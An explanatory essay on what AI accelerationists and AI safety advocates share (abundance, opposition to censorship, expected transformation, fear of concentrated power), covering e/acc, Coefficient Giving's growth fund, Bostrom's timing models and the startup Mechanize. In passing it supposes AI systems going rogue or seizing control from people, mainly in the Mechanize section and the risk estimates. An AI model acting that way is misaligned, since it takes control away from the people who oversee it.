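# What AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates agree on, and whether it has brought them together

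## Accelerationists, AI safety advocates and four beliefs they share

AI accelerationism and AI safety advocacy are two loose movements, both strongest in Silicon Valley, that disagree about how fast people should build artificial intelligence. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, with few restrictions. AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that people should respond with research, rules or delay. The camps have been openly hostile to each other since 2023. Yet many people in both look forward to material abundance, dislike state censorship, expect AI to transform the world and fear that a few people will end up controlling it. It is much less clear whether this agreement has changed what anyone did.

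Dividing the debate into two camps is a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides, and the differences within each camp matter for what follows.

### Who the accelerationists are

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke that some people took seriously. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out a theory for e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

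The theory starts with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such form, since things that copy themselves use up energy faster, and the two founders treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence speeds up this process by helping living things find resources. The theory treats companies and states as bigger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism, which moves resources toward whichever of them prove useful, as a kind of intelligence.

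The policy argument draws on Fisher's theorem from population genetics, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. On this view, regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and regulators steer badly anyway because they work from crude models of a chaotic system. The conclusion is that people should help the process along wherever it leads. The outcome may not include humans, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

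England's theory is contested, and even if it is right, the universe's tendency toward something doesn't make that thing good. One reader made this point under the essay by imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but prefers to let her nutrients return to the ecosystem because that is the will of the universe. The theory also gives no clear grounds for condemning altruists and regulators as unnatural, since, as a commenter noted under *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, they came out of the same universe as everybody else.

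Many people support e/acc without relying on the physics. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes a venture capitalist for whom e/acc just means that "progress can only be cured by more progress".

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the most prominent of the investors. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023, puts the accounts of both e/acc founders at the top of its list of "patron saints" but drops the indifference to human survival. Andreessen argues that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to get technology. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the other 98% goes to society.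 He also argues that if AI can cure diseases, delaying it kills people, and he calls deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". As a technology investor, he has an obvious interest in believing this, though that doesn't make it false. His firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) on its site on January 1, 2026, so it evidently still stands by the message.

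Accelerationists in government have more power and are less philosophical. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, when his 130 days as a special government employee ran out. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Six months later, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, still described Trump's policy as an "accelerationist AI doctrine". In the same month, Sacks said of public fear of AI that "this is becoming a panic", in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks accepts some discipline on AI companies, but he wants it to come from product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm, and opposes requiring government approval of models beforehand,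 according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Dean Ball is an accelerationist only in the broad sense of wanting faster development and few restrictions, and he is not e/acc. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" but said he worries about the future because some technological revolutions have gone badly for the people living through them. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, he puts the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) within 20 years at 80–90%. He fears that early regulation could lock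 in the bad outcomes it was meant to prevent. Someone with those forecasts could come to support a particular bill without giving up his philosophy, which is harder to imagine of Verdon.

### Does e/acc still exist?

*What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suggests that e/acc "barely exists". It suggests that the movement is kept alive by annoyed opponents, journalists who need somebody to quote against AI safety, and trolls who enjoy playing the villain. The writer had spoken to about three e/accs, each with a different, unorthodox worldview.

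One commenter replied that e/acc was "a brief meme, which died", and another said, as evidence, that the large London meetups had stopped. A third traced the movement to right-wing frustration with moralizing politics, and said its members started out as political rivals of the people worried about AI and simply took the opposite position. A self-described e/acc answered that the group is real but decentralised, and that many members don't use the label. Another commenter argued that far more people hold the view than post about it, because anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will want AI sooner but has no reason to explain why on a forum.

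Another explanation is that e/acc faded because it succeeded. *The slow death of the accelerationist* describes the movement as "for the most part, dead" because belief in AI "simply became normal" and no longer set anyone apart. A commenter on the piece added that e/acc had wanted an unregulated technology sector and had got one. *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer by a staff member of a journalism centre that receives EA money, says e/acc peaked in 2024 and its spirit passed into the "Tech Right" around Trump.

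This evidence is all anecdotal, and much of it comes from a forum whose users never liked e/acc. Still, the accounts don't contradict one another. Fewer people used the label as people who wanted roughly the same policies took office, so evidence about what accelerationists do has to come mostly from investors and officials.

### Who the AI safety advocates are

The safety camp started out wanting acceleration. *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list whose members were drawn to the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would rapidly outgrow human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, joined as a teenager and around 1998 declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible to be the Interim Meaning of Life". In 2001 he began trying to work out how to design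 a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The safety camp's early hope for the singularity probably explains some of its resemblance to the accelerationists today.

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, and effective altruism began in Oxford philosophy. Effective altruist thinkers gradually decided that extinction was the worst thing that could happen to future generations and that AI was a likely cause of it. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was very sceptical at first, but it made AI risk an official area of grantmaking in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it.

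Some AI safety advocates are researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on ways to check whether they do. Some of these researchers work at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have publicly supported the cause since 2023.

Some companies build the technology they warn about. Seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Defenders of Anthropic argue that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, shame its competitors into matching its commitments and warn governments when something goes wrong. Many people around Yudkowsky consider Anthropic's position hypocritical.

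Policy and advocacy groups try to influence governments and the public. The Future of Life Institute writes open letters, and ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew a little over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

Finally, some want a halt. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told interviewers in September 2025 that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI, KPBS (2025) reported. Soares and Anthropic's founders both think AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about whether to build it.

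### How the camps became enemies

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of Silicon Valley treated AI safety as a harmless intellectual hobby. In March 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute called on labs to pause training any model stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Over a thousand people signed it initially. Yudkowsky thought the letter too weak and wrote in *TIME* that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) repeated the phrase that week. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

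Accelerationists saw this as an attempt to get the state to shut down their work, or to hand the field to a few large firms that could afford to comply. Andreessen's manifesto that October listed "existential risk" as one of the names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign". Verdon began calling effective altruism a "death cult".

The worst moment came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. One e/acc supporter called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". This seems to have been largely wrong. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part and that the directors mainly feared Altman was centralising power and escaping oversight. So the event that most divided the camps may have been about a worry they share. The feud continued anyway, and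 two years later Sacks was blaming public dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Behind the insults is a disagreement about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Verdon as putting the chance at "zero or near zero". If he is right, delaying AI leads to more deaths and has no benefit. If the chance is even a few percent, hurrying risks everyone's life, and most people never agreed to that risk.

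### The four beliefs

The philosopher Émile Torres has called the quarrel "a family dispute". That goes too far, but the common ground is real.

The two sides' views on abundance can be hard to tell apart. Andreessen believes in "making everyone rich, everything cheap, and everything abundant". On the safety side, *What is up with e/acc* lists the usual accelerationist talking points, including that AI will "cure diseases, make new materials and do all jobs", and notes that practically everyone in AI safety accepts them. Verdon's theory is an exception, because its goal is the growth of intelligence and energy use, with human comfort at best a by-product. Since 2023 the safety camp has also taken in people whose main worry is unemployment, and who may not welcome a machine that does all jobs.

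Accelerationists are more vocal than safety advocates about their distrust of state censorship. Andreessen counts "speech control and thought control" among his enemies. Many safety advocates share the libertarian instinct. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, donated to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression when it defended students facing deportation over pro-Palestinian views, saying he was "impressed with their principled stance". Accelerationists in office have been the least faithful to this belief, issuing an order against "woke AI" in 2025. Safety advocates who would restrict open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) also accept that the state may forbid some kinds of publication, which they would call arms control and an accelerationist would call censorship.

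Both camps also expect AI to change nearly everything, though they disagree about whether the change will be good. Andreessen writes that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", and Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety research firm, says that "we're absolutely facing an extinction threat". Some accelerationists expect less upheaval. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Sacks rejected the "doomer" story in August 2025 and maintained that humans are still in control. Part of e/acc's appeal has always been the thought that AI is safe because it will be fairly ordinary. The safety advocates who don't expect such sweeping change are mostly newcomers, who can worry about how chatbots affect children without expecting superintelligence.

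Of the four beliefs, the fear of concentrated power is the one where similar wording covers the most disagreement. Andreessen's list of enemies includes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels". *A guide to the AI tribes* summarizes the complaint that now unites much of AI safety as "these for-profit companies are accumulating enormous power". But Andreessen thinks markets prevent monopolies, so he fears the state and the firms it protects, while many safety advocates fear the AI companies themselves. Some people in each camp don't share the fear. Sacks and his allies tried in 2025 to take AI regulation away from the fifty states, which seems inconsistent with a fear of central control. On the safety side, a worldwide ban would need a very strong authority to enforce it, and *What is up with e/acc* mentions safety people who think Anthropic should take over the world as fast as possible.

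### What counts as convergence

Talk is cheap, and both camps produce a great deal of it. The cases from 2023 to 2026 can be put in four grades, from the weakest evidence of agreement to the strongest:

1. Similar statements. People in both camps say much the same thing, separately.
2. Praise across the divide. Someone in one camp publicly credits a person or an idea from the other.
3. A joint proposal or institution. Members of both camps put their names or money behind the same text, fund or organisation.
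4. A cost. Someone changes a position, or spends money or votes, and gives something up by doing so.

The lower two grades are rhetorical overlap, and the upper two are convergence. Bayeslord's announcement that e/acc had nothing against alignment research and that "reliability engineering is valuable work" was grade 1, because it didn't require e/acc to spend any money or effort. Alexander's call for his readers to congratulate Ball on his White House job was grade 2, because it was friendly but involved no sacrifice.

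The higher grades also need care. Signing a joint letter can require no sacrifice. A company may suffer heavily for a stand it would have taken anyway to protect its business, in which case the shared belief explains little. A useful test for each case is whether the people involved would have acted the same way if the other camp had never existed. The test will miss private persuasion, and there may well have been some.

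It also leaves out agreement with people who belong to neither camp. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the attempt alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Their opposition suited safety advocates who wanted states to be free to act. But Bannon, who distrusts technology companies, and Warren, who wants to regulate them, belong to neither camp. Accelerationists lost the vote, but that does not mean they changed their minds.

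Some agreement is also inevitable because the debate has more than two sides. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides it into three positions: boosters, doomers, and realists who think both exaggerate. On any yes-or-no question, at least two of the three must give the same answer, so if every shared answer counted as convergence, convergence would be everywhere. In June 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun described to Qureshi "AI populists" who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power. That view alone would count as convergence with half of each camp.

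Even a jointly written text can fail on these grounds. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote a piece with the *AI 2027* team about where they agree. It would be a clear grade 3 if Narayanan and Kapoor were accelerationists, but they belong to neither camp and think AI is a normal technology, like electricity.

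## Enthusiasm for abundance and the cost of delay

On March 11, 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety, said it would also fund efforts to accelerate economic growth. Its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) promises at least $120 million over three years to speed up science and technology and lower the cost of living. Good Ventures, the organisation's largest funding partner, committed $60 million, and other private donors matched that amount. The announcement names only one of those donors, Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe and helped start "progress studies", a movement that looks for the causes of human progress and tries to increase it.

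If a shared love of abundance ever led the two camps to work together, this fund is a likely place to find it.

### What the fund pays for

Much of the announcement could have come from an accelerationist. It argues that new ideas drive long-run growth because many people can use the same idea at once, and it cites an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research returns $14.40 to society. It also argues that regulation, even when "well-intentioned", has made housing, energy and medicine artificially scarce. Andreessen's manifesto, on a16z's website, makes much the same point: "We have a problem of poverty, so we invent technology to create abundance."

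The fund mostly pays for policy change, and only occasionally for inventing or providing things. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund* lists more housing in expensive cities, faster permits for energy projects, quicker clinical trials, more visas for scientists, better science funding and more capable government. The fund also supports the abundance and progress movements themselves.

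Most of this work was already under way. Open Philanthropy had given almost $27 million since 2015 to housing reform and the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") groups that campaign for it. It had also given over $20 million since 2021 to innovation policy, including founding support for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. One grantee, Open New York, helped pass the "City of Yes" zoning reform, which the city's planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also credits grantees with leading the campaign for SB 79, a California housing law.

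The newer grants include $900,000 from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Scientific Integrity for its Medical Evidence Project. Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute — Annual Conference* records another grant of $100,000 for a 2025 progress conference whose themes included AI. Open Philanthropy also gave $10,000 to the Abundance Conference and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, even though the event was about housing, energy and infrastructure.

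### Whether accelerationists joined in

Collison comes closest to an example of convergence, because he put money into the same fund as AI safety's main donor. But wanting faster science and cheaper housing doesn't make him an accelerationist. Many safety advocates want those things too, without wanting AI built with few restrictions. None of the accelerationist investors, officials or e/acc founders appears in the fund's announcement, though some may be among the donors it doesn't name.

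The staff don't come from that world either. The team that Coefficient Giving introduced on the fund's blog came mainly from think tanks, universities, government and journalism. Matt Clancy, the economist who leads it, doubts that even human-level AI would cause explosive economic growth.

It is also hard to argue that anyone gave something up. Open Philanthropy was funding housing reform seven years before e/acc existed. Good Ventures' own spending on these causes rose only from about $15 million a year to about $20 million, so most of the new money came from other donors. AI safety didn't lose out either, since Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The fund would probably have looked much the same without the accelerationists.

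Caleb Watney's appointment at Coefficient Giving, a safety funder, may matter more than the grants. Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress and has spent his career working to remove bottlenecks, has since joined the funder to oversee both its work on American AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund. His appointment could change how the funder approaches AI rules, though it isn't evidence on its own that the approach has changed.

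The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* never mentions AI by name. It notes that fifty years of 2% annual growth raises incomes by about 170%, compared with 65% at 1%, and argues that if invention speeds up, slow approvals will do more harm. So the fund and the accelerationists agree about houses, drug trials and power lines, but they never disagreed about these.

### Astronomical waste

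The same enthusiasm leads people to opposite advice about AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why twenty years before the camps split. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what sounds like an extreme case for acceleration. Stars are burning and their energy is going unused. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential human lives. If simulated minds count too, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

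Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should concentrate on safety, even though this reasoning seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would waste entirely. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

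The argument depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, which holds that the people who matter are mainly those already alive. If none of them will live to see the cosmic future, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if there is even a small chance that technology will stop ageing within their lifetimes, they have an enormous amount to gain from getting it soon. They then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed.

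Andreessen's claim that delay kills people fits the person-affecting view well. E/acc's founders have cosmic ambitions that resemble Bostrom's, which should make them worry a great deal about losing the whole future. But because they are indifferent to biological life, they might not consider it a loss if an AI replaced humanity and spread through the galaxy.

### What a year of delay costs

A rough calculation shows how much the case for delay depends on these assumptions. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so the delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

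The threshold moves in proportion to how much good the AI would do:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |

How much the delay improves safety matters just as much. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost by waiting two years and nine months. A cut of a tenth of a point would offset a wait of a little over three months. If rival developers carry on, or researchers waste the time, the delay may not reduce the risk at all, and 30 million people whom AI could have saved would still die each year.

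Counting lives also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. Most people who die in a given year are old, and if AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing 300 million years of life. Extinction would mean losing about 328 billion, at 40 years per person, so the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. The higher figure of 0.37 makes sense only if AI gives the old roughly as much extra life as the young, which would require curing ageing.

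Counting future people lowers the threshold. If humanity's survival would allow ten times as many people to live later as are alive now, and they count equally, the threshold falls from 0.37 percentage points to about 0.03. If each counts for a tenth as much as a living person, it is 0.18. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one ten-millionth of a percentage point. That is more than three million times smaller than the person-affecting threshold, a larger difference than any plausible disagreement about medicine would make.

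### One in a thousand, or one in two

How fast AI development should go also depends on how likely AI is to go rogue. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, interviewer Rob Wiblin said that someone who puts the risk at one in 1,000 should want to go full speed, because the benefits "far outweigh that relatively remote risk". Someone who puts it at one in two, he said, should find the same policy "completely crazy". Wiblin's own estimate was around 10%, which he called almost the most inconvenient number to have because it leaves the right policy unclear.

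The arithmetic supports him, at least for people now alive. If the total risk from AI is 0.1%, a year's delay wouldn't be worth it even if it made AI perfectly safe. At 1%, the year would have to remove more than a third of the risk. At 10%, it would have to remove about a twenty-seventh, which seems achievable but isn't guaranteed. At 50%, removing less than a hundredth would be enough.

Buterin agreed about the awkward middle and compared it to COVID. If the disease had been no worse than flu, people would have ignored it, and if it had killed 45% of those infected, they would have agreed to shut everything down. They argued about how to respond because its severity fell between the two.

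Verdon puts the probability of doom near zero, while the leaders of the halt movement consider doom close to certain. They agree that a world with diseases cured and wealth abundant would be wonderful, but this does nothing to bring them together. It may even drive them further apart, because the more good they expect from that world, the worse delay seems to Verdon and the worse extinction seems to the halt movement.

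Wiblin's contrast weakens if future people count as much as people alive today. On the 2003 figures, eliminating a one-in-1,000 risk would justify a million-year delay. Someone with that view would need a different reason to favour speed, such as one Wiblin mentions, that advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up the part of the argument he had left open and asks what pace would be best for people already alive. He deliberately sets aside future generations and more exotic possibilities. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with dangerous surgery for a heart patient, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day.

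The simplest version allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

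Nobody has to choose between now and never, so the next version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the speed at which safety work reduces the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is a little over nine years, and the launch still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. If it halves each year, the best wait is about four years. If it shrinks by only 1% a year, the formula recommends launching at once, because waiting achieves so little. Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a middling pace.

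Other assumptions change the timing but not the overall pattern. Caring less about distant years favours waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, in which case it favours speed. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also favours waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to live.

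The most useful version of the argument, Bostrom's, separates the time before the technology exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers now have to work on weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. A pause helps most once the system exists, and the best one usually lasts months or a few years. In some cases, it is better to hurry beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

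That phrase describes a policy that would give accelerationists speed now and safety advocates a pause later. But when the time comes to pause, the leading developer may have a rival close behind. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, and he notes that any lead at present is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but he fears that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, that enforcing it could require a totalitarian apparatus, or that computing power could accumulate in the meantime and make the eventual jump in AI capabilities more abrupt.

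The formula also overstates the harm of a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths annually in a world of 8.2 billion, more than three times the real number. Bostrom needs the higher rate to get an average remaining life of 40 years, but people's risk of dying is low now and rises as they age. With today's death rate, and an AI risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the same rule would delay launch until that risk fell to about 6%, instead of 19%. Starting from Wiblin's 10%, that would mean waiting a few years, whereas Bostrom's version would mean launching immediately.

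The choice of whom to count matters even more. People alive today care about their children and about whether humanity goes on, and a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves most of that out. Bostrom considers love for grandchildren but suggests that love for ageing parents roughly cancels it. That may be right for deciding whether to wait five years, but it seems much less convincing for weighing the end of everybody's descendants. The model also omits outcomes worse than death and includes anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence only as a side case, although such medicine would remove much of the reason to hurry.

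The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. He also did not change sides to write it. He already held in 2003 that people who care mainly about the living should weigh speed against safety, as the paper now does.

### Whether an accident would be worse for accelerationists

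Accelerationists could have a reason for caution even if they think extinction is very unlikely. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a LessWrong post, argues that governments follow public opinion and that visible disasters turn opinion against a technology more than anything else does. Nuclear power is statistically safer than fossil fuels, yet it has stagnated for decades, which the post attributes more to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima than to environmental activists. An accelerationist who thinks beyond the next few months should therefore accept modest safety rules now to avoid an accident that brings decades of restriction.

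The post also argues that if small disasters would finally make the public demand a halt, safety work that prevents them may keep development moving toward a much larger one. It compares such work to fitting a car for rough ground "so that it can drive more smoothly off a cliff".

The post was a joke. Its writer asks readers to "note the date of posting" and warns against using elaborate strategies on complicated systems, then concedes that this warning is a weak argument. Several readers discussed the question anyway. One rejected the advice to safety advocates but thought e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown now in return for more powerful AI later. Another replied that an elaborate strategy could in principle be right, but that its proponent could seldom show that it was.

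A third reader noticed that the analogy leaves out the arms race, because all three accidents happened in civilian nuclear power. If governments see AI as a weapon, a disaster might shut down chatbots while military projects continue in secret, with less outside scrutiny. Nuclear power also faced rising construction costs, so the accidents may not be the only cause of its decline.

Even without those problems, the argument would persuade only some accelerationists. It assumes an accident bad enough to frighten the public, which someone who thinks AI is basically safe doesn't expect. For those who do expect one, the difficulty is that even if one company accepts the burden of being careful, a careless competitor can still have the accident that ruins the industry's reputation. The natural remedy is a rule that binds every company, which most accelerationists are trying to avoid. They can also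 argue that the nuclear story shows how hard restrictions are to remove once they exist, which is close to Bostrom's worry about pauses that never end.

The argument is still the best reason for an accelerationist to support safety measures without accepting the safety camp's view of the risk. Accelerationists can accept it without changing their values and with only a modest change to their forecasts. If it had persuaded many of them, accelerationist investors would probably be asking for binding safety rules as a form of insurance.

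### Data centres

The 2026 disputes over data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI, pit enthusiasm for building against the wish for caution. Developers want quick permits and plenty of electricity. Neighbours worry about power bills, water and noise, and people who want AI to slow down have their own reasons to side with the neighbours.

Supporting both abundance and AI safety is awkward. *28 Thoughts* describes many fights over development as contests between incumbents and challengers, such as a city's residents and the people who would like to move there. The Abundance and Growth Fund usually helps the challengers, and in a data centre dispute the challenger is often an AI company. The fund doesn't list data centres among its priorities, but it does list faster permits for energy projects. Cheaper, more plentiful power makes AI easier to build, whether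 or not the donors want that.

Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres would probably slow AI a little, although people will mostly argue about them for other reasons. Under his model, safety advocates have little reason to welcome this, because blocking construction delays AI before the dangerous systems exist, when he expects an extra month to improve safety less than it would later. Yudkowsky and Soares have more reason to welcome obstacles to building, because they want a ban that covers computing infrastructure as well as research. But the ban they propose is global, whereas a county can refuse only a data centre proposed there, and the developer can build it elsewhere.

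## The belief that AI will transform the world: the founding of Mechanize

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures how fast AI is improving and forecasts where it will lead. Open Philanthropy was among its funders, and people with very different politics use its figures. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, has pointed out that *AI 2027* relies heavily on Epoch's research, though he disagrees with the forecast's outlook.

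In April 2025 three Epoch researchers started Mechanize, a company to speed up AI. Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded it, stayed for about another month. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced that the founders would work toward "the full automation of the economy" and wanted its benefits as soon as possible. It gave the size of the market as the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year.

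Mechanize's backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch, an investor active in effective altruism. Patrick Collison also invested. Five weeks earlier, he had been the only outside donor named in Open Philanthropy's announcement of its abundance fund.

### What the company has done

Mechanize describes its business as selling "RL environments" to the leading AI labs, and doesn't train AI models itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, receives a grade and is adjusted to earn better grades. An environment is a simulated workplace that supplies the tasks and the grades. A task might be to add a feature to a program or find a bug in unfamiliar code.

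The company has concentrated on software engineering so far. In May 2026 it published a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. A month earlier it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. One of the investors was Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman.

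In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. Under the proposal, Mechanize would continue to exist, keep ownership of its technology and grant Google a non-exclusive licence, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal by September 12 and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Google DeepMind since August. He joined DeepMind, whose head had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, about sixteen months after leaving an institute with AI safety funding.

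The founders had bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One investor defended Mechanize on the same ground, saying he worried far more about the geniuses than about economically useful AI. A critic asked whether he still thought so once the company turned to RL environments, which help develop both. The critic had a point, because software engineering is both an ordinary job and a large part of what AI labs do. A model that learns it can therefore help build the next model.

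### How the founders got from the forecast to the company

Barnett and his co-founders expect AI to replace practically all human labour and cause explosive economic growth. Many AI safety advocates expect the same and want to slow AI development for that reason. The founders disagreed with them about three other things.

The founders disagreed with the safety camp about takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize control from people. They find the usual arguments for it weak, and Barnett had been saying so in public for years. They also expected slower change than many in the safety camp do. They thought the big changes would take a few decades and spread through the whole economy, which would give people more time to notice trouble than if automated AI researchers improved one another inside a single lab. Sevilla, who helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, similarly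 became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now worries less about a violent takeover than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence.

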